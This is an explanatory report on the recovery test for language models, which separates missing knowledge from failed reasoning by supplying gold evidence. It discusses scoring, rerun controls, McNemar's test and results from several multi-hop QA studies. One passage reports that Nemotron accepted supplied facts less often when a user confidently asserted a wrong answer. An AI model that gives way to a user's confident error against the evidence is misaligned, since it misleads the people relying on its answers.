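# Telling missing knowledge from failed reasoning in language models by supplying the missing facts

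## Two reasons for a wrong answer and a test to tell them apart

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and people use it to answer factual questions, among other things. A wrong answer has two broad explanations. The model may have lacked a fact it needed, or it may have had all the necessary facts but failed to combine them. The wrong answer alone rarely shows which explanation is correct, so researchers have tried giving the model the missing facts and asking again to see whether it answers correctly.

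The question "Who is Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham's aunt?" comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions that Ho, Nguyen and colleagues generated from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, 2020). Answering it takes two facts and one inference. The facts are that Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun. The inference is that Mary is Humphrey's aunt, because a mother's sister is an aunt.

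Suppose first that a model never learned who Humphrey's mother was. It may understand the word "aunt", but it has nobody to apply the rule to, so it will either decline to answer or name a plausible noblewoman of the period. More thinking will not help much, because the name of a fourteenth-century duchess is hard to guess or to infer from other facts. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) slightly overstates this in claiming that if a model lacks the knowledge, no amount of repeated sampling or longer reasoning can produce an accurate answer, since lucky guesses happen and some facts follow from others.

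A model can also answer wrongly when it has the facts it needs. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) gave this question to GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on a failed attempt and then tries again. In each of five attempts, the model read that Eleanor was Humphrey's mother and that Mary was Eleanor's sister, but it answered "Eleanor" every time. In its notes between attempts, it planned further checks on the family relationships, which it had already read. With a different correction method, the model had both facts after two reads, but it then turned to the relatives of Humphrey's father and wrongly answered "Lady Anne Neville".

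The model may still be able to make this inference, because a model can fail to reason from the facts in front of it on one occasion and succeed on another. In a separate run that Diehl and Lim recorded as an illustration, the model again produced a wrong candidate after reading the right paragraphs. A fresh call, given only the question and the collected text, then correctly answered Mary de Bohun.

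The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that lacks facts needs to get them through further training or a search engine. If a model mishandles facts it already has, giving it more documents won't help and may do harm.

### Terms and scoring

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it has learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A *closed-book answer* draws on parametric knowledge alone, because the prompt (the text the model receives) contains the question and no documents. In *retrieval*, the usual alternative, a search program called the retriever finds documents that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. *IRB* (2026), which presents a method for generating factuality benchmarks, distinguishes four cases by whether the answer is in the model's parametric knowledge and whether the retriever finds it. In the case relevant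 here, where the model lacks the knowledge and the retrieved documents are accurate, all the models tested performed reliably.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with reference answers. Many benchmarks also include *gold evidence*, the passages or facts that the makers marked as needed for the answer. Many papers call this "oracle" evidence. For the question about Humphrey, the gold evidence is a paragraph about him and a paragraph about Eleanor. Ho and colleagues required the paragraph about the first person to mention the linking person (Eleanor) but not the answer (Mary), so that answering the question would require both paragraphs. The question is therefore a *multi-hop question*, one that requires joining two or more facts, called hops, in sequence. The benchmark also supplies eight *distractors*, paragraphs that resemble the question in wording but do not help to answer it.

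Gold evidence does not always support the expected answer. When Ho and colleagues checked 100 of their questions by hand, they found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not match the database fact behind the question. For instance, their automatic procedure could treat a sentence describing Rakel Dink as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation as evidence that Hrant Dink was her husband. Gold evidence can also leave out other correct answers. Humphrey's father was a son of King Edward III, so the king's daughters were Humphrey's aunts too. Ho and colleagues aimed for a single correct answer only within the two gold paragraphs, so a model that named Edward's daughter Isabella from memory would be marked wrong despite being correct.

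*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. For Humphrey, it might be three short lines, one for each fact and one for the inference. Documents in the prompt affect this reasoning as well as the facts the model has. *IRB* reports that all its models wrote less reasoning when retrieved text was available. An experiment that adds facts may therefore also change how the model reasons.

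*Exact match*, one of two standard scores for short answers, gives a point only if the answer and the reference are identical after normalisation, which typically removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. It can therefore mark a correct answer wrong for using a different name from the reference. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 124 multi-hop questions on which eight models never achieved an exact match, and attributed 18 of these failures to differences in format, such as "NBC" instead of "National Broadcasting Company".

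*F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The answer "Mary" has P = 1 and R = 1/3 against the reference "Mary de Bohun", so its F1 is 0.50. The answer "Eleanor de Bohun" shares two of its three words with the reference, so P and R are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. The second answer names the wrong sister but scores higher because its family name matches. Exact match gives both answers zero.

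### The test and its usual reading

The test has three steps.

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep the ones it answers wrongly.
2. Ask those questions again with the missing facts in the prompt.
3. Count the answers that become right.

The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right once the model is given the missing facts. In Humphrey's case, the experimenter would add the paragraphs about him and his mother, and the model would recover if it then answered "Mary" rather than "Eleanor". If a model misses 200 questions and gets 120 of them right once it has the facts, its recovery rate is 60%. Drawing conclusions about reasoning from this rate requires further assumptions.

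Researchers usually attribute a wrong answer to missing knowledge if supplying the facts corrects it, and to failed reasoning if it doesn't. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of explanatory questions in chemistry, states this expectation and tests it. It first sorted two models' errors based on their written reasoning. Some errors came from misreading a chemical structure and others from gaps in chemical knowledge. In a third group, which the paper calls attribution errors, the model had the structure and the chemistry right but misjudged which feature was mainly responsible for an effect. The study then added expert-checked structural information and chemical knowledge to the prompts. Chemical knowledge raised accuracy on the knowledge-gap questions from 16.7% to 70.0% for one model and from 13.3% to 65.6% for the other, but most attribution errors persisted even with both kinds of information.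 On 100 questions that both models had already answered correctly, the additions made no significant difference.

This case strongly supports the usual reading, because two quite different ways of sorting the errors largely agree. Even so, roughly three in ten of the questions labelled as knowledge gaps were still answered incorrectly after the chemical knowledge was supplied.

Other papers use the test only to identify failed reasoning. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific multi-hop questions, attributes wrong answers to a "reasoning deficit" when the model had retrieved every gold fact. Its definition of these failures includes vague paraphrases that don't name the required entity, which could result from poor wording as easily as from poor reasoning.

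*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure without supplying any facts. It samples several continuations from a given point in a model's reasoning. If at least one reaches a correct solution, the paper treats the obstacle as an "execution bottleneck"; if none does, it treats the obstacle as a "knowledge bottleneck", meaning that further reasoning alone cannot reliably reach or use the needed information. This sense of "knowledge" is looser than the one in the recovery test. By this rule, five failures in five attempts, as on the Humphrey question, would look like a knowledge bottleneck, although both facts were in the text the model had read. The recovery test has a problem too, because a model may hold a fact in its weights and fail to produce it when asked. Supplying the fact would then fix this *recall failure* rather than a lack of knowledge. The rest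 of this report examines whether either half of the usual reading holds up.

### Two early experiments

A version of the experiment dates from 2018, before today's kind of language model was in general use. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 multiple-choice questions in elementary science. A crowd worker wrote each question by combining a core science fact, such as "metal conducts heat", with a more everyday fact of the worker's choosing, such as "steel is a metal". The resulting question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon.

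Mihaylov and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the questions with no outside facts, and a fifth that also received both of the facts behind each question. On 500 development questions, the fifth network answered 405 correctly, including 69 that the other four all missed. All five networks missed another 42. The network with the facts therefore correctly answered 69 of the 111 questions (62%) that every network without them missed.

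The paper's counts differ slightly. In its main text, all four networks fail on 23.6% of the 500 questions, which would be 118. The rate is between 58% and 64%, depending on where the seven extra questions belong, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

A more important limitation is that no network answered the same question both with and without the facts. The comparison is between different networks, and the one with the facts had been trained to use them. Two of the four networks it beat did not use the question. One rated how plausible each option sounded, and the other picked the option least like the rest, so their wrong answers are hardly evidence of a gap in scientific knowledge. Blind guessing among four options would also get about 28 of the 111 questions right. The 62% is a precursor of the recovery rate, and it would be a mistake to compare it with modern figures.

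The supplied facts also varied in how much reasoning they left to the model. One question says that frilled sharks and angler fish live far beneath the surface of the ocean and asks what people therefore call them. The answer is "deep sea animals", and the second fact supplied was that angler fish and frilled sharks are examples of deep sea animals. Across the test questions, the core science fact alone raised accuracy from about 50% to 56%. Adding the second fact raised it to 77%, compared with roughly 92% for people.

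Mihaylov and colleagues offered three explanations for the 42 questions that stayed wrong. Sometimes the core fact did not help with its own question. In many cases the second fact was noisy, incomplete or only distantly related. Sometimes the facts were sufficient but the network could not combine them, and only this third explanation concerns reasoning. One of the 42 questions asks which of four options is not a layer of the Earth. The facts supplied were that the crust is a layer and that "the last layer is the outer core". The network wrongly chose the inner core, but a careful reader who trusted the second fact might have chosen it too.

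By 2022 retrieval had become common, which raised the same puzzle in practice, because a wrong answer from a system that combines a retriever with a language model could be the fault of either part. BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, studied this on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that each come with up to 25 statements, of which up to 12 are necessary for the answer. For the main comparison they paired the retriever Contriever with a version of Google's Flan-T5 that has about 250 million parameters. They specified exactly how many statements the retriever should fetch.

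| Retriever's result | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one necessary statement | 290 | 54 | 19% |
| Found every necessary statement | 50 | 17 | 34% |

The 33 wrong answers in the lower row would usually be read as reasoning failures, and some of the study's examples do look like that. In one, Flan-T5 (here with a different retriever) was asked what allows two students standing ten feet apart to hear each other talk. It had statements that talking produces sound and that sound travels by vibrating air, but it answered "a microphone".

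BehnamGhader and colleagues concluded that the retriever was more to blame, citing the rise from 19% to 34%. But the two rows contain different questions. A retriever is more likely to find all the statements a question needs when there are two than when there are twelve, and questions that need only two are probably also easier to answer. Some of the 15-point difference may therefore come from easier questions. The lower row also has only 50 questions, so the 34% could easily have been 25% or 45%.

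The 34% also depends on the scoring. The study counted an answer as right if its F1 was at least 0.5, a threshold that "Eleanor de Bohun" would pass. The opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, seems to have been common. In an easier condition, where the prompt contained one sentence that was enough to answer the question, BehnamGhader and colleagues read 50 of Flan-T5's responses and found that 32% were correct but had a low F1 because they were wordier than the reference or worded differently. Even the largest Flan-T5 they tried, with 11 billion parameters, averaged only 59.7 out of 100 on F1 in that condition, against 51.8 when it had to work from several retrieved statements. Most of its shortfall from 100 was therefore present even when it had no facts to combine. If the scorer rejected correct answers at a similar rate in the lower row of the table, a fair number of the 33 supposed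 reasoning failures were correct answers that were worded differently from the reference or were longer.

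## What a recovery rate measures and what must be assumed

Both early experiments compared different networks or different questions, so neither could show whether a model's answer to a given question changed from wrong to right. Asking the same model each question twice, first without the evidence and then with it, does show this. Each question then has one of four outcomes.

In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer 25,870 factual questions from memory. They then gave the model its first answer and five Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and had it answer again. A larger Llama model graded both answers.

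| | Right with evidence | Wrong with evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without evidence | 44.33% (preserved) | 3.05% (harmed) | 47.38% |
| Wrong without evidence | 9.32% (repaired) | 43.30% (unrecovered) | 52.62% |
| Total | 53.65% | 46.35% | 100% |

The recovery rate, R, is therefore 9.32 / 52.62, or 17.7%. The *harm rate*, H, is the share of right answers that became wrong, which is 3.05 / 47.38, or 6.4%. In one harmed case, Llama had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. It switched to Anne of Cleves after it was given a passage that called Boleyn his second wife and then mentioned Anne of Cleves.

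These passages came from an ordinary search and sometimes lacked the answer, so 17.7% does not measure how well Llama reasons from the facts it needs. But the calculation is the same with gold evidence.

### What two accuracy figures leave open

Let A0 be the accuracy without evidence and A1 the accuracy with it. The answers that are right with evidence are those that were right before, less the fraction H that the model lost, plus the fraction R of those that were wrong before:

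A1 = A0(1 − H) + (1 − A0)R

Subtracting A0 from both sides gives

A1 − A0 = (1 − A0)R − A0·H

For Llama, the gain is 9.32 − 3.05 = 6.27 points. Systems with the same gain can behave very differently. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues point out that a system gains three points if it repairs 3% of all answers and harms none, and also if it repairs 13% and harms 10%. If half the answers were right to begin with, R is 6% in the first case and 26% in the second.

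*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) compared add-on memories for a language model on 38,627 questions. ResMem corrected 704 answers and harmed 381, while MLP Memory corrected 633 and harmed 482. The two memories changed nearly the same number of answers, but ResMem's net gain was more than twice as large (323 versus 151).

A paper that gives only A0 and A1 therefore leaves R undetermined. Solving the identity for R gives

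R = (A1 − A0 + A0·H) / (1 − A0)

and since H can be anything from 0 to 1, R lies between (A1 − A0)/(1 − A0), or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of 1 and A1/(1 − A0). If accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, R is somewhere between 25% and 50%. For Llama the range runs from 11.9% to 100%, which is close to no information at all.

The same problem arises in causal inference. If evidence is the treatment and a right answer the outcome, R corresponds to the probability of sufficiency. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) defines this as the share of untreated cases without the outcome in which treatment would have produced it. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest bounds possible from the separate success rates with and without treatment. They also showed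 that the bounds can shrink to a single number under further assumptions, one of which is that the treatment never does harm. A language model, unlike a patient, can answer the same question again with no memory of the first attempt, so experimenters who have the answers to each question on file have little excuse for reporting only the two accuracies.

Physics and mathematics teachers met the identity long before. They often measure a course by its *normalised gain*, (A1 − A0)/(1 − A0), which is the lower bound on R, and PhysPort's *Normalized gain* cites the criticism that this measure implicitly assumes that students lose nothing. Dellwo (2010), in *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change*, split the measure into its parts. In the symbols used above,

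(A1 − A0)/(1 − A0) = R − H·A0/(1 − A0)

Dellwo gave 24 calculus questions to 125 first-year students at the United States Merchant Marine Academy before and during a course. Of the answers that were right at the start, 14% were wrong at the next test. Because the students initially answered about 59% of the questions correctly, these losses alone put the normalised gain about 20 percentage points below the share of initial mistakes that the students corrected.

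### Answers that come right by chance

Even if we know R exactly, we can't tell from R alone what effect the evidence had. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that failed a question once may answer it correctly the next time without help.

Suppose a model has failed 400 questions. It failed 100 of them by chance, since it normally answers them correctly half of the time. It always fails the other 300 without the evidence, but answers 120 of them correctly with it. When the experimenter asks all 400 again with the evidence, the model correctly answers those 120 and about 50 of the 100 it had failed by chance. The measured recovery rate is 170/400, or 42.5%. A *rerun control*, which asks the failed questions again with nothing added, would have produced about 50 correct answers, or 12.5%. The difference of 30 percentage points is the effect of the evidence.

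Chance inflates the harm rate too. A model with 100 unlucky failures probably had about 100 lucky successes, and it will get half of those wrong when asked again. PhysPort raises the same doubt about students, noting that research could not establish whether their losses were real or only followed lucky guesses. The spurious repairs and spurious harms cancel in the identity, so accuracy is the more trustworthy figure here, although it is less informative.

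How much a rerun recovers depends on how many questions are unstable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that on many benchmarks the variation between a model's answers to the same question matters more than the variation between questions, at least at ordinary randomness settings. Wang also found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy, describes the model's success rates on individual questions well. Under this distribution, the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, with some in between.

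The curve determines the share of failures that a rerun is expected to recover. If x is the chance of success on a question, that share is the average of x(1 − x) divided by the average of 1 − x. The curve has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/2, so the share is p/2. A rerun would therefore recover 25% of failures for a model with 50% accuracy and 2% for a model with 4% accuracy. Wang's main examples are from mathematics and programming, and factual recall may vary less between runs. At the lowest randomness settings, a rerun would change almost nothing, but adding any text to the prompt could still change the answer to a borderline question, and a rerun without added text would not detect that.

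The highest recovery rate in recent work comes from a study without this control. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard multi-hop questions, and collected their wrong closed-book answers. When the prompt included passages from the gold documents, the models answered correctly in 1,641 of the 1,843 cases they had got wrong, a recovery rate of 89%. They answered each question once per condition, with a fair amount of randomness. They also retried the failed questions without evidence, but only with their earlier wrong answer in the prompt, and they mostly repeated it.

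Luck cannot explain much of the 89%, however. The study also supplied on-topic passages of similar length that did not contain the answer. When the prompt also included the model's earlier answer as a tentative guess, the gold passages beat these neutral ones by 87.3 points, so at most 12.7% of the answers can have been right with neutral passages. Adding a neutral passage is still not the same as a rerun, because Gemma, one of the four models, declined to answer in 58% of its responses with neutral passages, and those responses could not be right by luck.

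The four models also contributed unequal numbers of the 1,843 failures, from 285 for Qwen3.5 to 542 for Gemma, and the failures included no questions that a model had declined to answer. Each model's R therefore describes its own set of confident errors. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), which calls a similar figure a "rescue rate", warns that it is not comparable to ordinary accuracy. Comparing R between two models can also mislead, because a model that knows more may be left with harder failures.

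### Testing whether the difference is real

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether paired answers differ by more than chance. It ignores the questions on which both conditions agree and asks whether the disagreements lean to one side. With b questions right only in one condition and c right only in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using this formula for 25 or more disagreements and an exact calculation for fewer.

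The exact calculation treats each task whose outcome changed as a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur with probability 20/512, or 3.9%.

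A recovery rate should be based on a comparison between the evidence condition and the rerun. In the example with 400 failures, the model answers about 145 questions correctly only with evidence (120 stable and about 25 unstable) and about 25 unstable ones correctly only on the rerun. This gives χ² = (120 − 1)²/170, or about 83, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparing the evidence condition with the original answers is a mistake, because the experimenter kept only failed questions and no answer can get worse. Even useless evidence would then produce about 50 repairs and no harms, and the test would return a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵. In an experiment by Diehl and Lim, a model chose up to two extra paragraphs for each of 1,248 failed questions, and 174 answers became right. They report a p-value of 8.35 × 10⁻⁵³, which is exactly the value for 174 repairs and no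 harms, so it adds nothing to the count of 174 as evidence that some answers changed.

### Measuring against what gold evidence achieves

A recovery rate takes 100% as its target. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses the model's own score with gold evidence instead. The measure, ONCU (oracle-reference normalised context utilisation), combines three scores of one model on the same questions:

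ONCU = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score without evidence, and S_oracle is the score with gold evidence alone. S_c is the score in the condition under study, such as a long text that mixes the gold passages with distractors. The formula gives 0 if the text did not raise the score and 1 if it helped as much as gold evidence alone. Setting S_oracle to 1 turns the formula into the lower bound on R.

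The recovery rate depends on all three scores. Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with evidence, but one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, and gold evidence would bring either to 0.90. The first has gained 0.50 of a possible 0.80, or 62.5%, and the second has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%. The gain alone isn't enough to determine the rate, because a gain of 0.30 is 75% of a possible 0.40 but 37.5% of a possible 0.80.

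If gold evidence brings no improvement, the denominator is zero or negative and ONCU is undefined. This can happen when the model already knew the answers, or when the gold passages leave out something useful.

Xia tested five open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on 900 questions each. Of these, 200 were synthetic, 200 came from HotpotQA (multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles) and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the source of the question about Humphrey. The models answered each question under four conditions: no evidence, gold evidence alone, all passages including distractors, and three chunks of text that a keyword search had picked from those passages. This produced 18,000 answers. The table gives the lowest and highest lenient F1 score among the five models.

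| | Synthetic | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no evidence | 0.00–0.02 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.19–0.31 |
| F1, gold evidence alone | 0.90–1.00 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.73–0.80 |
| F1, all passages | 0.51–0.73 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.47–0.63 |
| F1, retrieved chunks | 0.85–1.00 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.36–0.41 |
| ONCU, all passages | 0.52–0.76 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.37–0.61 |
| ONCU, retrieved chunks | 0.84–1.00 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.22–0.38 |

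On the synthetic questions, the models used the facts almost perfectly when given them alone, but lost much of the benefit when the facts were placed in a long text. On the Wikipedia questions, they did better with all the passages than with the retrieved chunks, probably because the keyword search often missed a passage that a multi-hop question needed. Stronger search methods narrowed the gap.

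ONCU measures how well a model uses evidence in a long text relative to how well it uses the same evidence alone, so a high value does not rule out bad reasoning. A model that reasoned badly from the gold passages would have a low S_oracle, but it could still reach an ONCU of 1 if it did equally badly with those passages in a long text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, scores with gold evidence alone were still 0.20 to 0.27 below perfect, and ONCU does not count that shortfall.

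The averages also need some care because Xia computed ONCU within small groups of similar questions and dropped the groups where it was undefined. This removed 8 to 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups. In the three models with a detailed breakdown, all the dropped groups held comparison questions, which the models already answered well without evidence. The 200 synthetic questions formed 134 groups, so most groups contained only one or two questions, and a ratio from one question is crude. Xia also capped values at 1, which matters because gold passages are not always the best evidence. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 0.975 on the synthetic questions with retrieved chunks and 0.903 with gold evidence.

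### Assumptions behind the usual reading

R is usually interpreted as the share of failures caused by missing knowledge, and 1 − R as the share caused by failed reasoning. This interpretation depends on several conditions, any of which can fail. The evidence must be sufficient, must not give the answer away, and must leave the reasoning as hard as it was. The model must process the evidence and treat it as true, and the scoring must be sound.

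Sufficiency is harder to judge than it looks. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this standard to MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark that supplies 20 passages with each question, including the gold ones. Gemini classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. On a separate set of 115 difficult cases, its classifications matched human labels 93% of the time.

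*ConRAG* (2026) used a narrower check and found a much smaller figure. It looked for links in the gold reasoning chain that no gold document supports, and found at least one in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and 95 of 6,785 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (1.4%). On either count, some MuSiQue questions that stay wrong with gold evidence are not failures of reasoning. But we can't simply subtract the number of questions with insufficient evidence from the number of wrong answers, because models often answer correctly from insufficient text. Joren and colleagues found that leading models did so 35% to 62% of the time. Most of these answers probably came from memory, but some could be guessed because the question had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied the one fact the model lacked.

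Leakage, by contrast, raises the recovery rate. It occurs when a model can pick the answer out of the passages without joining the facts, for instance because the question asks for a city and the passages mention only one. Pagadala and colleagues included a question only if the assembled gold passages contained the answer word for word, and they note that the passages need not contain every step leading to it. The answer's presence is not leakage in itself, since an answer that is a name has to appear somewhere. But the 89% recovery rate could include many cases of leakage, and only a separate test, such as removing one of the linking facts, would reveal them.

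Evidence makes the reasoning easier even without leakage. To answer the question about Humphrey from memory, a model has to work out that it needs his parents, recall who they were, and then look for their sisters. If the prompt contains one paragraph about Humphrey and one about his mother, the model no longer has to work out whom to look up and only has to join two facts. A model that recovers has therefore shown only that it can join the facts it was given.

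The comparison also fails if the instructions change along with the evidence. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer all 147 times. When the passages were removed, that instruction had to be removed too, and the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Without passages, it said correctly that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the retrieved text did not mention the team. A harm rate from this experiment would mostly measure how well the model followed the instruction.

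The length of the text can determine whether a model uses a fact. In a larger set of synthetic questions, Xia varied the length from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For Qwen2.5-14B, ONCU with the full text fell from 0.999 to 0.163, but it stayed at 1.000 when a search picked out the relevant part. The reasoning required was the same throughout. An experimenter who tested only the longest texts and counted every unrecovered answer as a reasoning failure would have badly misjudged the model.

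A model may also read a fact and not accept it. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, the same gold passages with and without its own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. It recovered 73.2% of its errors without the earlier answer and 57.2% when the conversation included that answer as a confident statement. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, the rate fell to 40.3%. Counting every unrecovered error as a reasoning failure, the usual reading, would put their share at 27%, 43% or 60%, even though the model, questions and passages were the same. The other three models' recovery rates hardly changed after their own confident statements, so the effect may depend heavily on the model. Any experiment that shows a model its failed attempt before supplying the facts risks mistaking a failure to accept them for a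 failure of reasoning.

Bad scoring can create false recoveries as well as hide real ones. Suppose a model answers "NBC" from memory and exact match marks it wrong because the reference is "National Broadcasting Company". If the supplied passage uses the full name, the model may copy it and count as recovered, though it has learned nothing and reasoned no better. Scoring hid recoveries in another experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, in which Nemotron could search for documents but already had the decisive passage in its prompt. Without the wrong answer in the prompt, it scored 12 out of 26, which rose to 14 when the scorer accepted answer lines in bold type. In 19 of 51 runs with the passage in the prompt, with or without the wrong answer, Nemotron searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer. It had been right 89% of the time when given the same passages and questions without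 search.

### What follows from recovery and from non-recovery

Even if all the assumptions hold and chance plays no part, R and 1 − R are not the shares of failures due to missing knowledge and to bad reasoning, because a model can fail a question for both reasons. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 50 it lacked a fact but could have reasoned correctly, in 20 it had the facts but reasoned badly, and in 30 it lacked a fact and would have reasoned badly anyway. Supplying the facts repairs only the first 50, so R is 50%. But missing knowledge played a part in 80 of the failures and bad reasoning in 50, so the two shares add up to 130%.

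In this ideal case, 1 − R is the share of failures in which the model's reasoning would have gone wrong even with the facts. R underestimates how often knowledge was missing, because a failure can involve both missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. This may be true of the chemistry questions that were labelled as knowledge gaps but stayed wrong after the model received the knowledge. To separate them from pure reasoning failures, an experimenter would have to check whether the model knows each fact on its own.

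Right and wrong answers given after the evidence is supplied also differ in how much they establish. A right answer is evidence that the text was good enough, that the model read it, relied on it and combined the facts, and that the scorer recognised the answer. Leaving aside luck and leakage, it shows that the model can finish the task given these facts. It does not show that the facts were missing from the weights, because the model may have stored them but failed to recall them. It also does not show that the model could have identified which facts to look for.

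A wrong answer shows only that at least one of these things went wrong, and often nobody can tell which. Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers for which the text seemed sufficient. Some came from a failure to combine the information and others from a reference answer that contradicted the source, but in a substantial number of cases they found it hard to determine the cause.

Several small faults can also combine to lower the recovery rate substantially. Suppose the evidence is sufficient for 95% of the questions, the model reads it in 95% of cases and treats it as true in 95%, and the scorer accepts 95% of right answers, all independently. A model that never made a reasoning mistake would then recover only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of its failures, and the other 19% would count as reasoning failures under the usual interpretation.

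## Failed questions asked again with the missing passages added

Diehl and Lim, who recorded the failed attempts on the Humphrey question, also ran a nearly minimal version of the recovery test, with a rerun control. Their method, Evidence-Inference Reconstruction, separates reading from answering. A model first receives the question and the titles of the accompanying paragraphs, ten for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and twenty for MuSiQue. It reads up to six of the paragraphs, one at a time, and keeps notes on what it has concluded and what information is still missing. A new call to the same model then produces the final answer from the question and the text of those paragraphs, without the notes or any provisional answer. Diehl and Lim tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, for 6,000 answers in total.

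Exact-match scoring marked 2,758 of these answers wrong. In 1,510 of those cases, the model had read every paragraph that the benchmark marks as necessary. In the other 1,248, it had left one necessary paragraph unread (1,047 cases), two (194) or three (seven). Diehl and Lim added the unread paragraphs to the text and repeated the final call. They left the earlier wrong answer out of the prompt so that it could not influence the new one.

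| | Wrong answers | All marked paragraphs read | At least one unread | Right after adding the unread ones | Right after the model chose more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Haiku 4.5 | 457 | 286 | 171 | 46 (27%) | 20 (12%) |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 412 | 192 | 220 | 68 (31%) | 39 (18%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Haiku 4.5 | 398 | 368 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 344 | 265 | 79 | 18 (23%) | 15 (19%) |
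| MuSiQue, Haiku 4.5 | 593 | 220 | 373 | 89 (24%) | 35 (9%) |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4.1 Mini | 554 | 179 | 375 | 111 (30%) | 62 (17%) |
| All | 2,758 | 1,510 | 1,248 | 335 (27%) | 174 (14%) |

With the missing paragraphs added, the model correctly answered 335 of the 1,248 questions it had failed, a recovery rate of 26.84%, and average F1 on the failed questions rose from 21.08 to 49.73 out of 100. When Diehl and Lim repeated the call with unchanged text, the model answered only 17 correctly (1.36%), and F1 rose by 1.22 points. It answered 13 questions correctly in both conditions, 322 only with the added paragraphs, and four only without them. McNemar's statistic is about 308, so chance can't explain the difference.

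However, these 335 errors make up only 12% of the 2,758 wrong answers, because in more than half of the failures the model had already read everything the benchmark marks as necessary. This varies greatly by benchmark. Haiku 4.5 had missed at least one marked paragraph in 63% of its errors on MuSiQue but in only 8% of its errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Letting the model choose what to read

A model that corrects its answer when given the right paragraph may not have been able to choose that paragraph itself, so Diehl and Lim also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model chose up to two more paragraphs for each of the 1,248 failures. It saw only the question, the text so far and the unread titles. This repaired 174 failures (13.94%), about half as many as adding the marked paragraphs did. The model's own choices repaired nearly as many failures as the marked paragraphs on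 2WikiMultiHopQA (18 against 21), but fewer than half as many on MuSiQue (97 against 200). MuSiQue offers twice as many paragraphs to choose from, and titles probably give little help to a model that has not yet worked out which person or place it is looking for.

That experiment used the benchmark's labels to identify the failures. A working system doesn't have such labels, so Diehl and Lim also offered further reading on all 6,000 questions. The models generated requests for it on 2,915, including 1,260 that they had already answered correctly. 211 wrong answers became right and 83 right answers became wrong, which raised exact match from 54.03% to 56.17% but took 37% more model calls. The recovery rate was 7.7% of all wrong answers, and the harm rate was 2.6% of all right ones.

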